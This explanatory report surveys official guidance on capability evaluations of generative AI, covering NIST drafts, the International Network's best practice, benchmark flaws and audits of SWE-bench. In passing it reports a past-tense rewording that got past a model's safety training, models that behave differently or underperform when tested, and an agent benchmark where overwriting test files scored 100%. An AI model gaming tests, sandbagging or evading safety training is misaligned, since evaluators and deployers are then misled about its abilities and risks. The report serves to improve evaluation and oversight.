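# Standards for capability evaluations of generative AI, and how results are meant to guide deployment and safeguards

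## What is a capability evaluation, and what is it for?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system can do on defined tasks. Most models tested this way are generative, meaning that they learn patterns from large amounts of data and then produce text, images, sound or computer code. Developers run these tests while building a model and again before releasing it. Governments run them to find out whether a model could endanger the public, and businesses run them, or read other people's results, before buying. Public safety is a concern because the same ability can be used to help or to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, gives the examples of systems that write working code, which can also help to write malware, and systems that summarise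 scientific papers, which might help someone to plan an attack.

### Models, systems and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and returns an output, such as an answer. Today's models mostly learn their abilities from data, rather than following rules written by a programmer. An AI system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, a web search tool or a filter that blocks certain requests. People use systems, and a model may perform better or worse as part of one. But much of the research has focused on models, as Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) pointed out in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its counterparts abroad agree that systems need evaluating too, but have not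 settled on how.

The most common tool for evaluating capabilities is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models or systems. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Others ask for open-ended answers, which a grader marks against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that no person marks the individual items in an automated benchmark, and that another language model often does the scoring. Capability evaluations can also take other forms. Specialists may judge the work by hand, or testers may give a model tools and leave it to work through a long task.

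*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses a recruitment example to show why evaluators should know their purpose first. In the example, 20 of 100 applicants for a job are strong. One program shortlists 30 people, 18 of them strong, so it finds 90% of the strong candidates (its recall) and 60% of its shortlist is strong (its precision). Another program shortlists 12 people, 11 of them strong, for a recall of 55% and a precision of 92%. Which program is better depends on whether the employer cares more about missing strong candidates or interviewing weak ones, and the employer has to decide that before anyone can interpret the scores.

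A security evaluation works in much the same way. Testers give a model software whose flaws they already know, count how many it finds, and see whether it can use them to break in. Bengio and colleagues report that, in one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same score measures an ability that defenders can use to repair flaws and attackers can use to exploit them.

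### Propensity, safeguards and uplift

Governments and developers may have several questions about AI and hacking, and whether a model can break into a computer is only one of them. Each question needs its own test, and much confusion in public debate comes from using the result of one test to answer a different question.

A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which a high capability score doesn't show. A model that can attack a server may never do so unless a user asks. To check whether it would attack unasked, testers could give it an ordinary job, such as repairing a slow website, and record whether it attacks anything.

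The kind of red-teaming most relevant here is a test of safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, and a red team tries to get the harmful help anyway. This is sometimes easy. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. They also warn against being reassured when a red team finds nothing, since teams with little time or limited access often miss flaws. Many writers use "red-teaming" more broadly, for any adversarial search for faults in an AI system.

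A human uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people perform a task. One group attempts the task with the system, another attempts it with the usual means, such as internet search, and the uplift is the difference between their results. If 40% of novices succeed with the model and 30% without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, even if the model alone scores 90% on written questions about the same subject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes such studies from its definition of capability evaluation because they test the effect of the AI's help on people, much as a medical trial tests the effect of a drug.

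A model that refuses every question about explosives will score zero on a test of knowledge about explosives, even though it may have that knowledge, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful models, therefore suggests that developers test a model without its safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. The Network likewise allows evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of an ability to adjust their prompts until the model stops refusing. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation.

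### Capability and risk

The institute that wrote the misuse guideline is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its magnitude. A test score may be relevant to both, because a capable model could make an attack more likely to succeed or make a successful attack worse, but it measures neither directly, since both also depend on many other factors.

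The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists many of the factors that affect whether a model's capability leads to harm. Someone must want to do harm and have the resources to do it. Most serious harms require a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them, while the rest require equipment, materials or a means of distribution. The attacker may already have a tool that does the job better. Controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a chatbot can explain. Two models with the same evaluation score can therefore pose quite different risks, and the risk from a single model can vary from place to place and over time.

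### What people do with the results

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the most demanding use of a test. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the cause may be a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or too little time, and an attacker may later remove the obstacle. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks testers to account for any gap between their own effort and the effort a real adversary could make. To limit expense, it suggests starting with cheap tests, often automated ones, and using costly, precise tests only if the results are inconclusive or point to a danger. This works when the cheap test's task is easier than causing the harm it stands for. A model that fails simple questions about a pathogen probably cannot guide someone through growing it, but a model that answers them all may still be of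 little use in a laboratory.

The standard of proof should be high here because a mistake means releasing a dangerous model without precautions. It should be highest when a developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that define it) for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

Developers need less evidence to turn safeguards on than to leave them off, because leaving them off rests on the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Many developers now set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which stated safeguards will apply. Several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, Bengio and colleagues write, their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. No one had shown that the models would do so. Acting on this doubt seems reasonable, since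 a false alarm costs the developer money and inconveniences honest users, but the developer can relax the safeguards once better evidence arrives.

People also use evaluations to compare models. For this purpose, the Network insists on scoring every model the same way and warns against saturated benchmarks, on which the leading models all score too close to the top to be told apart. Some faults matter less in comparisons, since a scoring error that affects all models equally can leave the ranking intact even though each individual score is wrong. Misplacing a model in a public ranking usually does limited damage, so a moderate standard of evidence is enough. But if a developer argues that a new model is safe to release because it adds nothing to what existing models can do, the comparison becomes a claim about safety and needs stronger evidence.

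Choosing a product is probably the most common use of capability evaluations. When NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft in August, it included business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. But benchmark scores may not predict how well a model will perform in their own workplaces. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A buyer can often handle this risk by running a trial and cancelling if it goes badly. If mistakes would harm patients or job applicants, who had no say in the purchase, the buyer should ask for much better evidence before using the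 model at all.

Finally, developers test existing models to forecast what the next one will be able to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends studying "proxy models", which are already in use and likely to have abilities similar to the planned model's, and collecting evidence about how people misuse them and how well their safeguards hold. Developers can use the forecast to decide what protections to prepare. If it is uncertain, the institute advises measuring more often during training and planning for more protection. A rough forecast is harmful only if someone uses it in place of testing the new model, since abilities that nobody predicted can appear during training.

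### How far release decisions rest on these tests

Bengio and colleagues write that "highly consequential decisions" by companies and governments about releasing models "partially rely" on benchmarks and other model evaluations. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks commonly begin with a capability evaluation. If the result reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk, often with the help of red-teaming. It also chooses a form of release, perhaps to a few customers first, or through an online service that it can monitor and shut off. The evaluation strongly influences these later decisions but does not settle them, and a developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold.

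Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. They attribute the gap to three weaknesses. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to; in multiple-choice tests, for example, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models with good scores can still behave badly in real use, as with the warm-sounding models. And no set of tests can cover every way in which people will use a general-purpose system. Some models also distinguish tests from real use, or perform below their ability when tested. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Their evidence stops at the end of 2025, so it does not cover the most recent models, though greater ability seems unlikely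 to fix any of the three weaknesses.

### Guidelines, standards and laws

Instructions for capability evaluations vary widely in authority. A voluntary guideline, such as the misuse guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is advice. Its recommendations may not suit every case, and a developer may use other methods, ideally with a written explanation of why they work as well. Nobody certifies compliance or imposes fines, though the word "Standards" in NIST's name leads some readers to think otherwise. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge, which may be why advice has come first.

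The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop formal consensus standards through national member bodies, whose experts draft a text in committee, answer objections and vote on it. CEN and CENELEC are the corresponding bodies for Europe. Standards from all these bodies often contain requirements precise enough for an outside auditor to check. Compliance is voluntary in itself, but a customer can write a standard into a contract, and a law can refer to it. In the European Union, a company that follows a standard the European Commission has requested and officially listed is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

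A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree, and public authorities or courts can enforce it. The European Union and China regulate AI in different ways, while the United States and some other countries prefer other policy tools, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

The categories also overlap. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is law. The Network notes that the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity (sound conclusions about what happened in the test itself), external validity (results that hold under real conditions) and reproducibility. A company that signs the code accepts these detailed testing requirements as one way to meet its legal duties.

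## Which official documents set out how to evaluate capabilities?

Most official guidance on evaluating capabilities comes from NIST, and nearly all of it is still in draft. The main finished document is the best-practice guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. All of it is voluntary. Most of it covers how to measure what a model can do, though one draft covers how a developer should manage the risks. Very little of it explains how to use a score to make a decision.

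### The misuse guideline and the institute that wrote it

The oldest document is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented between the drafts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute then added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk, and two more that apply the guideline to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. For example, a chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe adds little marginal risk if a quick internet search turns up the same recipe.

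The guideline covers only deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. A model with these abilities counts even if safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. The definition is slightly circular, because a developer may have to test a model's capabilities to learn whether the guideline on testing them applies. It also excludes small specialised models, although the institute acknowledges that people can misuse those too.

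The institute took this definition from an executive order by President Biden. Donald Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI within a week of returning to office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, so the guideline lost part of its basis within two weeks of publication. NIST still accepted comments until 15 March 2025. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no later step, so NIST seems neither to have finalised the guideline nor to have withdrawn it. Developers can still follow it but cannot be sure that the current government supports it.

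In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the institute's name, making it CAISI, and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI's listed tasks suggest more continuity than the sharp break Investing News Network describes. CAISI would still test AI systems for capabilities that could threaten national security. It would also help industry write voluntary standards on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical misuse, the same dangers that the guideline's appendices cover.

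CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports. The order gives the new term the legal meaning of "artificial intelligence", so "SI" in the title of a NIST document does not refer to machines smarter than people. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The Network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also dropped "safety" from its name.

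### Guidance on running the tests

CAISI released the first draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers, businesses that deploy AI and outside evaluators. The draft covers language models and AI agents. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. Comments on 800-2 closed on 31 March. The Network still cited the January draft in July, and NIST does not seem to have issued a final version since.

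The Network built on 800-2 and wrote for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models. It assumes they will use existing tests, and it doesn't cover how to build new ones or interpret the results. The Network also leaves out tests of safeguards, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies, assessments by specialists and tests of AI agents. Much of its advice applies to agents too, but testing an agent raises further questions, such as how to isolate it from other computers. The Network refers readers to 800-2 and other sources for those. It chose to cover automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. That is a sensible place to start, but it means the only finished international document covers what is probably the easiest kind of test to run.

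The Network refers readers to a "starter kit" from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on several practical matters, including how many times to run each test and when to use an automated grader. The kit is about testing applications, the products that companies build on language models, so it covers topics that the Network's advice on models does not. Singapore and Japan both belong to the Network, whose best practice draws on its members' work.

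When CAISI released 800-2, it said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first draft of one, SP 2400-801, with comments due by 22 February 2027. Uplift studies are among the tests that the Network left out.

### Objections to the benchmark guideline

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which works against housing discrimination in the United States, and 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations responded to 800-2 in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They welcome the attempt to make evaluations more consistent, but argue that evaluators could follow the draft carefully and still miss serious harm.

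NFHA had tried out the draft on several language models that recommended houses to potential buyers. It looked for racial bias and for steering, the practice of guiding buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. It concluded that evaluators make the most important choices at the beginning, when they decide what to measure. The existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect this kind of discrimination, so a model could score well on them and still steer buyers. Staff who checked the raw data by hand also found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA gives no figures for any of this, so its trial doesn't show how often these problems occur.

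The groups want evaluators to test whether a model treats people differently because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, and whether its outputs leave some demographic groups worse off. They ask for stricter evaluation in housing, lending, employment, health care and other fields where mistakes can do great harm, with separate results for each demographic group and monitoring after deployment. They argue that lawyers and compliance staff should help set the objectives. They also want NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation reveals harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

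The groups ask NIST to "require" several practices, which it cannot do in a voluntary guideline. Many of their requests also go beyond capability evaluation. Steering, for example, depends on propensity, because a model that can recommend houses fairly may still not do so. CAISI could reasonably limit 800-2 to capabilities and address discrimination elsewhere. But a housing agency that reads a favourable benchmark report may assume that someone has checked the model for discrimination. The final version should at least make clear that a capability score is not evidence of fair treatment.

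Researchers at Princeton University also asked for a wider scope. In the introduction to 800-2, CAISI says it focuses on measuring capabilities, but that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. The Princeton researchers want reliability to be an objective in its own right, because they consider accuracy "necessary but insufficient". For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right on every attempt might get the same 80 right each time or a different 80, and a buyer would want to know which.

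CAISI said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not seem to have replied publicly to the civil rights groups. The groups may not learn whether it accepted any of their proposals until the final version comes out.

### A possible international standard

NIST is also preparing material for a formal standard on AI testing. In its "Zero Drafts" project, which began in March 2025, it gathers public comments, writes a proposal and passes it to a standards body, to try to speed up the slow process of setting standards. One of the project's two pilot topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST outlined its plan for this topic in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) and asked for comments by 12 September 2025. By the end of July 2026, NIST had published a full draft on the other topic, AI documentation, but the testing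 proposal was still an outline.

After writing the draft and taking comments, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States on the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. The committee must then propose it as a project, and the subcommittee must accept it. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

Even the finished standard would contain few instructions for testing generative AI. NIST wants a general framework for all sectors and types of AI system, because it thinks testing methods are changing too fast to standardise in detail. It plans to follow the structure of two international standards, one on software testing and one on managing AI within an organisation, and to fit the framework around current and future ISO and IEC standards on AI testing.

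The outline's definitions are its most useful part. NIST defines an evaluation as determining whether, or how far, something meets defined criteria. Verification is an evaluation against the specification the developers worked to, and validation is an evaluation against the needs of a particular use. Suppose a shop orders a chatbot that must answer within two seconds. A chatbot that answers in one second passes verification on that point, but it fails validation if it promises customers the wrong refunds. Testing is one method of evaluation that measures something by a strict and repeatable procedure, such as an automated benchmark.

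Validating a model requires knowing how it will be used. NIST observes that developers seldom know how customers will use their model, and that customers know what they need but lack the developer's technical knowledge. A developer's tests before release therefore cannot by themselves validate a general-purpose model for a particular hospital or bank.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft of another framework, AI 200-2, to help organisations assess the real-world impact of their AI systems, from simple statistical models to AI agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. NIST's first request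 was for advice on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so it had apparently not settled these terms a year after the outline. NIST has also not explained in its announcements how the two frameworks fit together.

### Different meanings of the same words

The table compares the documents' intended readers, scope and definitions of evaluation. It also includes the academic framework by Carro and colleagues, which has no official standing.

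| Document | Main readers | Scope | Meaning of "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse guideline, 800-1 (U.S. AI Safety Institute) | Developers of large general-purpose models | Deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models | No glossary entry |
| Benchmark guideline, 800-2 (NIST) | Technical staff who evaluate AI | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Mainly a measurement of capabilities |
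| Best practice (Network) | Third-party evaluators | Existing automated tests of models | A set of tasks presented to a model |
| Outline for a standard (NIST) | Anyone who assesses AI systems | All sectors and types of AI | A judgement of whether, or how far, something meets defined criteria |
| TEVV-Athlon, 200-2 (NIST) | Organisations that assess AI systems | Real-world impact of all types of AI | Part of a custom assessment built from Events and Tools |
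| Academic framework (Carro and colleagues) | Researchers, evaluators and policymakers | Capability evaluations of AI systems | A test of what a system can and cannot do |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to test capabilities but does not define a capability evaluation in its glossary. The nearest entry is "model performance", which it describes as a model's "capability and adaptability to a new task or unseen data". Developers have to infer what counts as a capability evaluation from an appendix that lists ways of measuring misuse risk. These range from multiple-choice questions to laboratory experiments in which people follow a model's advice. The Network defines capability evaluations more clearly, as tests of how well models perform certain tasks, but covers only automated ones.

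The documents differ on whether "testing" or "evaluation" is the broader term. In NIST's outline, testing is one method of evaluation, so a single evaluation may include several tests. The Network calls a single set of tasks an evaluation and a group of evaluations a "testing run". If a contract required a supplier to carry out an evaluation before delivery, running one set of questions would be enough in the Network's sense, but in NIST's sense the supplier would also have to judge the results against defined criteria.

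The Network is inconsistent about what counts as a "measurement construct", the thing that an evaluation measures. In its main text, a construct can be as specific as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, but its glossary defines a construct as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. A high score on a set of graduate-level science questions is fairly direct evidence of the ability to answer such questions. To treat a high score on a set of problems as evidence of mathematical reasoning, the evaluator also has to argue that the problems require it.

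People also use "uplift" loosely. FedScoop describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications, which Scale AI produced in partnership with CAISSI. Scale's research lead said her team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. But the results FedScoop reports are the models' own scores, generally about 50% and about 67% for the best, so DualChem is a capability evaluation rather than an uplift study.

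In June 2025, Carro and colleagues tried to organize this vocabulary. They collected existing terms and grouped them under seven headings: the evaluation's purpose, the task, the system under test, the inputs, the grading, the measurement and the analysis of results. Under each heading they list details that an evaluator could report, such as the system's version, its settings and the tools it can use. They also distinguish a criterion, such as the quality of a summary, from a metric, such as the number of words it shares with an expert's summary. Evaluators who confuse the two may forget to check whether the metric suits the criterion.

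This framework covers agents that work through several steps, which the Network leaves out. It would help readers compare reports that use different words for the same thing. But it describes current practice, with only occasional advice taken from other researchers, and no evaluator has to use it. Carro and colleagues tested it on only three papers.

### From a score to a decision

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guideline sets developers seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done. CAISI's 800-2 and the Network's best practice could help with part of the measurement, but they are about automated benchmarks, where the model usually works alone. The institute argues that for many tasks only a test of a person and an AI system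 working together gives a directly meaningful result. Until the uplift draft appeared in November 2026, the most detailed official instructions were therefore for tests that may reveal least about misuse.

The misuse guideline's appendix on measurement comes closest to bridging the gap. In it, the institute sorts tests by how closely they resemble real misuse. An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system is a close match. Making a harmless substance with properties similar to a weapon's is a safe substitute, and a test may also cover just one difficult step of an attack. General questions that are much easier than causing harm resemble misuse least. The institute also separates tests that can show how well a model would do at a dangerous task from those that can only show whether it does better than another model. This distinction helps evaluators avoid overclaiming, but it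 does not establish how high a score has to be before a developer should act.

An evaluator could follow all of the Network's advice and report with confidence that the best model answers 67% of DualChem's questions correctly. The model's developer could then use the misuse guideline to choose safeguards. But neither document explains how to convert that score into the chance that a novice makes something dangerous, or how to decide whether a score of 50% would be low enough to ignore.

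Models with the same score can pose different risks, and there are other good reasons to leave a numerical cut-off out of the guidance. The institute warns that the best ways to evaluate capabilities are still changing, so an official cut-off could soon be out of date. Developers might also treat any model just below it as safe.

If the question is left open, though, the developer decides what the score means, and it has a commercial interest in a lenient reading. The third-party evaluator probably knows more about the test's weaknesses, but the Network's best practice doesn't cover how to interpret results. Evaluators could be asked to state before testing which results would change their view of the risk, and why. The civil rights groups faced the same problem in housing when they asked NIST to recommend what should happen after an evaluation finds harm.

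## How should an evaluation be designed and run?

NIST AI 800-2 and the best practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describe much the same procedure. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and what to measure. They then choose a benchmark, write down how they will run it, adjust the set-up to suit the purpose, run the test, correct what went wrong and report the result. The Network's document covers elicitation in more detail.

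A harmless example shows how the steps fit together. A company that sells payroll software wants a language model to look for faults in new code before customers receive it. It is considering two models and asks an outside evaluator to test how well each finds faults in unfamiliar code.

### The purpose and the construct

The company will run its chosen model once on each change its programmers make. The evaluator should write down this intended use before looking at any benchmark. A security agency might test the same ability to learn how many faults an attacker could find with the model's help. The agency needs a different test from the company because an attacker can run the model hundreds of times and needs only one useful answer.

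The Network next asks for a precise, practical definition of the construct, with a note of what it leaves out. "Good with code" is too vague. A usable definition would be that the model, given a program it has not seen and a description of what the program should do, names the line that makes it produce a wrong result. This leaves out slow or untidy code, and it leaves out repairs. A model may find a fault without being able to fix it, so a test that gives marks only for working repairs would mix the two abilities.

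The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down their planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, and have them reviewed and approved before they start working with the model. This makes it harder to change what the evaluation is meant to test after seeing the results.

### Choosing a benchmark

The evaluator can now look through the public benchmarks and read some of their items. One obvious candidate is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each problem, the model receives a report of a fault in a program and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. This is related to what the company wants to know, but the benchmark mainly measures repair because the report already describes the fault. The code is also public, so a model may have seen it in training. Although developers often quote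 SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator should reject it for this job.

Suppose the evaluator finds a private collection of 200 small programs instead. Of these, 150 contain one known fault and 50 contain none. The programs without faults are included to test for false alarms, because programmers soon stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. The evaluator also asks a few experienced programmers to look for faults in a sample of the programs, for comparison. A model that finds 60% of the faults looks weak if the programmers find 90%, but strong if they find 40%.

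The Network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score. Software can easily check a line number, but it can't easily judge whether the model's explanation would help a programmer, which may matter just as much to the company. If another language model does the grading, the evaluator should compare its marks with human marks on a sample.

### Contamination, saturation and faulty items

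A benchmark is contaminated if the model has trained on its questions or answers, and the model may then score higher than it would on new problems. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to keep test data out of training data and to measure any overlap that remains. Evaluators can also keep the test secret, as NIST does in a programme it announced in July 2026 for models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

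An evaluation can also saturate, meaning that models do too well on it to reveal the limit of their abilities. The longest of UK AISI's hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the institute could no longer tell how long a task the models could handle.

A benchmark can also stop being informative when scores are still well below 100%, if some of its items are impossible. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such items from an older benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. When the best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the remaining problems.

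OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict, for example requiring a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem had not asked for. The remaining faulty problems had other faults.

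The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, and it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

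OpenAI therefore looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about every problem: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the correct solution and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. When a model's answers suggested substantial prior knowledge of a problem, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini gave exact details of one solution, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count of cases, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised the scores.

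OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated those tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It did not name a replacement, but said it hoped experienced developers would write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

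The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

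OpenAI's first audit probably understates how often tests accept incorrect solutions. It covered problems that a model had failed, which made it easy to find tests that reject correct solutions. But a test that accepts incorrect ones makes a problem easier to pass, so many of these tests would have fallen outside the sample. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found such errors in SWE-bench Verified as well. Agents could pass 5.2% of its problems with incorrect solutions, and 24% of the top 50 places on its public ranking were wrong as a result.

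Keeping the test secret would have prevented much of the contamination, but outsiders can't look for faults in a test they can't see. The payroll evaluator's private collection of programs has the same weakness. The evaluator could address this by letting a few independent engineers inspect the programs under a confidentiality agreement.

### Benchmarks for agents

Faults are especially likely in benchmarks for AI agents, partly because the grader has to judge a changed file, a booking or a piece of code rather than a simple answer. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had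 flaws in outcome validity.

One of them, τ-bench, includes customer-service tasks for an airline. In 38% of these tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking alone. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. The payroll test has the same weakness. A model that reports "no fault" every time gets all 50 sound programs right and scores 25%, and a model that lists every line as suspicious gets credit for finding all 150 faults. The evaluator should report detected faults and false alarms separately, and limit the model to one suspect line per program.

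The other errors were often large. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. OSWorld, which tests computer use, scored one agent 28 points too low in its web browser section because websites had changed since the tasks were written, which broke 13 of the section's 46 tasks.

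Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and used it to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is correct. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never carried it out. That mistake alone inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, enough to make a model seem much more dangerous than it was.

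These findings describe the benchmarks in 2025, and their maintainers may have fixed some of them since. Researchers have also begun to apply the checklist to new tests, such as the one in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), where agents try to improve on published machine learning results. The researchers withhold the final test data from the agent and use two other agents, one to compute the score and one to look for cheating. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

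### The protocol

The protocol is the full set of instructions for running the test, including the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the method of grading. The Network takes three principles for the protocol from NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

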